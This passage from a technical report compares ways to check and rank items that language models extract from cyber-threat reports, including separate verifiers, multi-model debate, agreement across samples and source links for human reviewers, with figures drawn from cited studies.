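The final check would not necessarily remove background mentions, because it compares a few sentences with the definition of a technique without checking whether the attackers in this case used it. For example, if the Norvik report described how a rival gang encrypted files in 2021, those sentences would match the definition.

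In *ARBITRA*, Jin and Shin (2026) rebuilt the system from its published prompts and tested it on two other collections, where F1 with GPT-4o was only 0.494 and 0.447. Their version may differ from the original, and Cheng and colleagues consider the labels in one of these collections unreliable. But the system still outperformed a single call, raising F1 with GPT-4o mini from 0.299 to 0.447 on one collection and from 0.354 to 0.426 on the other.

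The cut-off of 0.7 also doesn't suit every model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system had a lower F1 than a single call, 61.6% compared with 68.0%. Gemini approved 38.5% of the proposed techniques, while GPT-4o mini approved 15.7%. Raising Gemini's cut-off to 0.85 brought its F1 to 70.9%.

### A verifier from another developer

Models tend to favour their own mistakes, so a model from another developer should catch more of them, but there is little evidence of this for extraction. GPT-4.1 caught 78% of the unsupported items in the SafePassage test, which included output from Google's and Meta's models, but the paper does not report separate catch rates for each developer's output.

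A verifier can also miss errors it didn't make. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted mistakes in data that people had extracted from research documents, for a model to find. The model found one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four passages of unrelated text. It missed all 40 cells in which the researchers had swapped rows or columns, and cited page numbers as evidence that the wrong entries were correct.

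Qian tried a separate model built for calibrated decisions, which made 1,461 checks for about five cents. Whether it improved the ranking of items depended on how well its judgement of a short passage matched the gold annotation for the whole report. Like the models' self-checks, it failed the test that used inserted false sentences.

Several models with different instructions may do better than one. In ARBITRA, three fine-tuned models each list the techniques in a report. The system accepts the techniques that all three name. The models debate the rest, and another model scores their arguments. On 31 reports, this gave an F1 of 0.649. When Jin and Shin replaced the debate with a single verifier, F1 fell to between 0.327 and 0.573, mainly because the verifier rejected techniques that the reports supported.

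All these models came from OpenAI, so the gain did not depend on using models from different developers. The gain largely disappeared without fine-tuning. On the other collection, a single call to the stronger GPT-5.5 scored an F1 of 0.635 for techniques, compared with 0.554 for the debate.

### Using agreement to decide what people review

If people can review only some of the items, the pipeline has to choose which. Qian ran the extraction five more times with some randomness and counted how often each item appeared. For three ways of ranking the items, the table shows how many percentage points higher precision was among the top 30% than among all items. Each cell lists DeepSeek first and GLM second.

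| Wanted item | Agreement across samples | Number of mentions in the report | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | +17.9 / +22.5 | +36.7 / +34.0 | +4.2 / +31.9 |
| Vulnerabilities | +11.8 / +13.1 | +8.4 / +8.2 | +6.3 / +10.9 |
| Techniques | +15.3 / +15.7 | −3.4 / −6.3 | +6.6 / +7.6 |

Agreement helped with every type of item. With DeepSeek, for example, precision on groups was 32% overall and 50% among the top 30% ranked by agreement. Counting mentions worked even better for groups, probably because a report usually names the responsible group many times. But it made the ranking worse for techniques, whose standard names often don't appear in the text.

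The benefit to a reviewer varied more. For vulnerabilities, the top 20% of the ranking contained 96% of the correct items. If each item takes 30 seconds to check, a reviewer could find nearly all the correct ones in a list of 1,000 in 100 minutes instead of more than eight hours. For groups, 11 of the first 13 items were wrong, and reviewing from the top began to help only after about 30% of the list. Qian therefore recommends that people always review the top-ranked groups. These figures come from simulations with the gold annotation, not from timing analysts at work.

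Repeated samples can agree on a false item. After Qian inserted a sentence that tied a false vulnerability to the attack, the models returned that vulnerability in 89% of the samples on average. Checking agreement also cannot reveal a program that every sample omits.

The ranking still helped on a newer set of reports, but fixed cut-offs did not carry over, so a rule such as "accept anything that appears in four of five samples" would need adjusting for each collection. Sampling five more extractions from the full Norvik report would cost about 40 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's price, without prompt caching.

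### Giving reviewers links to the source

A reviewer also has to find the evidence for each item. *TRACE-CTI* (2026) points out that precision and recall measure a system's overall performance, but do not show which words support a particular label or whether anyone has reviewed it. Grounding can identify the supporting words, for example by linking each item to a sentence in the report.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which participants rarely clicked on such links. According to research cited in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), sources can make people more confident in their answers, and people engage more with evidence they can open on the same page. A link that nobody opens could therefore increase trust in a wrong item. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) adds that links do not show which statements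 are most likely to be wrong.

*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes an interface in which clicking on a sentence in a summary opens the original note and highlights the closest matching sentence. Clinicians liked these links, and the 46 participants gave the interface an average usability score of 86 out of 100. The researchers did not measure whether the links helped anyone find errors or work faster.

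The system also counted a summary sentence as verified if its embedding was similar enough to that of a source sentence. Sentences with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings, so this would be a poor substitute for reading the source.

In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked models' answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Highlighting the supporting facts helped them work faster, but the paper cites earlier research in which poor highlights made people less accurate.

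In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight heart patients. For some patients they had only the medical record, and for others they also had a model's summary with references to the original notes. Accuracy was 86.7% with the summary and 88.1% without it. The average time was 9.5 minutes with the summary and 10.3 minutes without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

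Yet all eight physicians said they were likely to use such summaries, and seven expected them to save time. They especially valued the references, but the study compared a summary with no summary, so it did not measure the effect of the references alone. When the physicians had the summary, they relied only on it for 69.5% of the questions.
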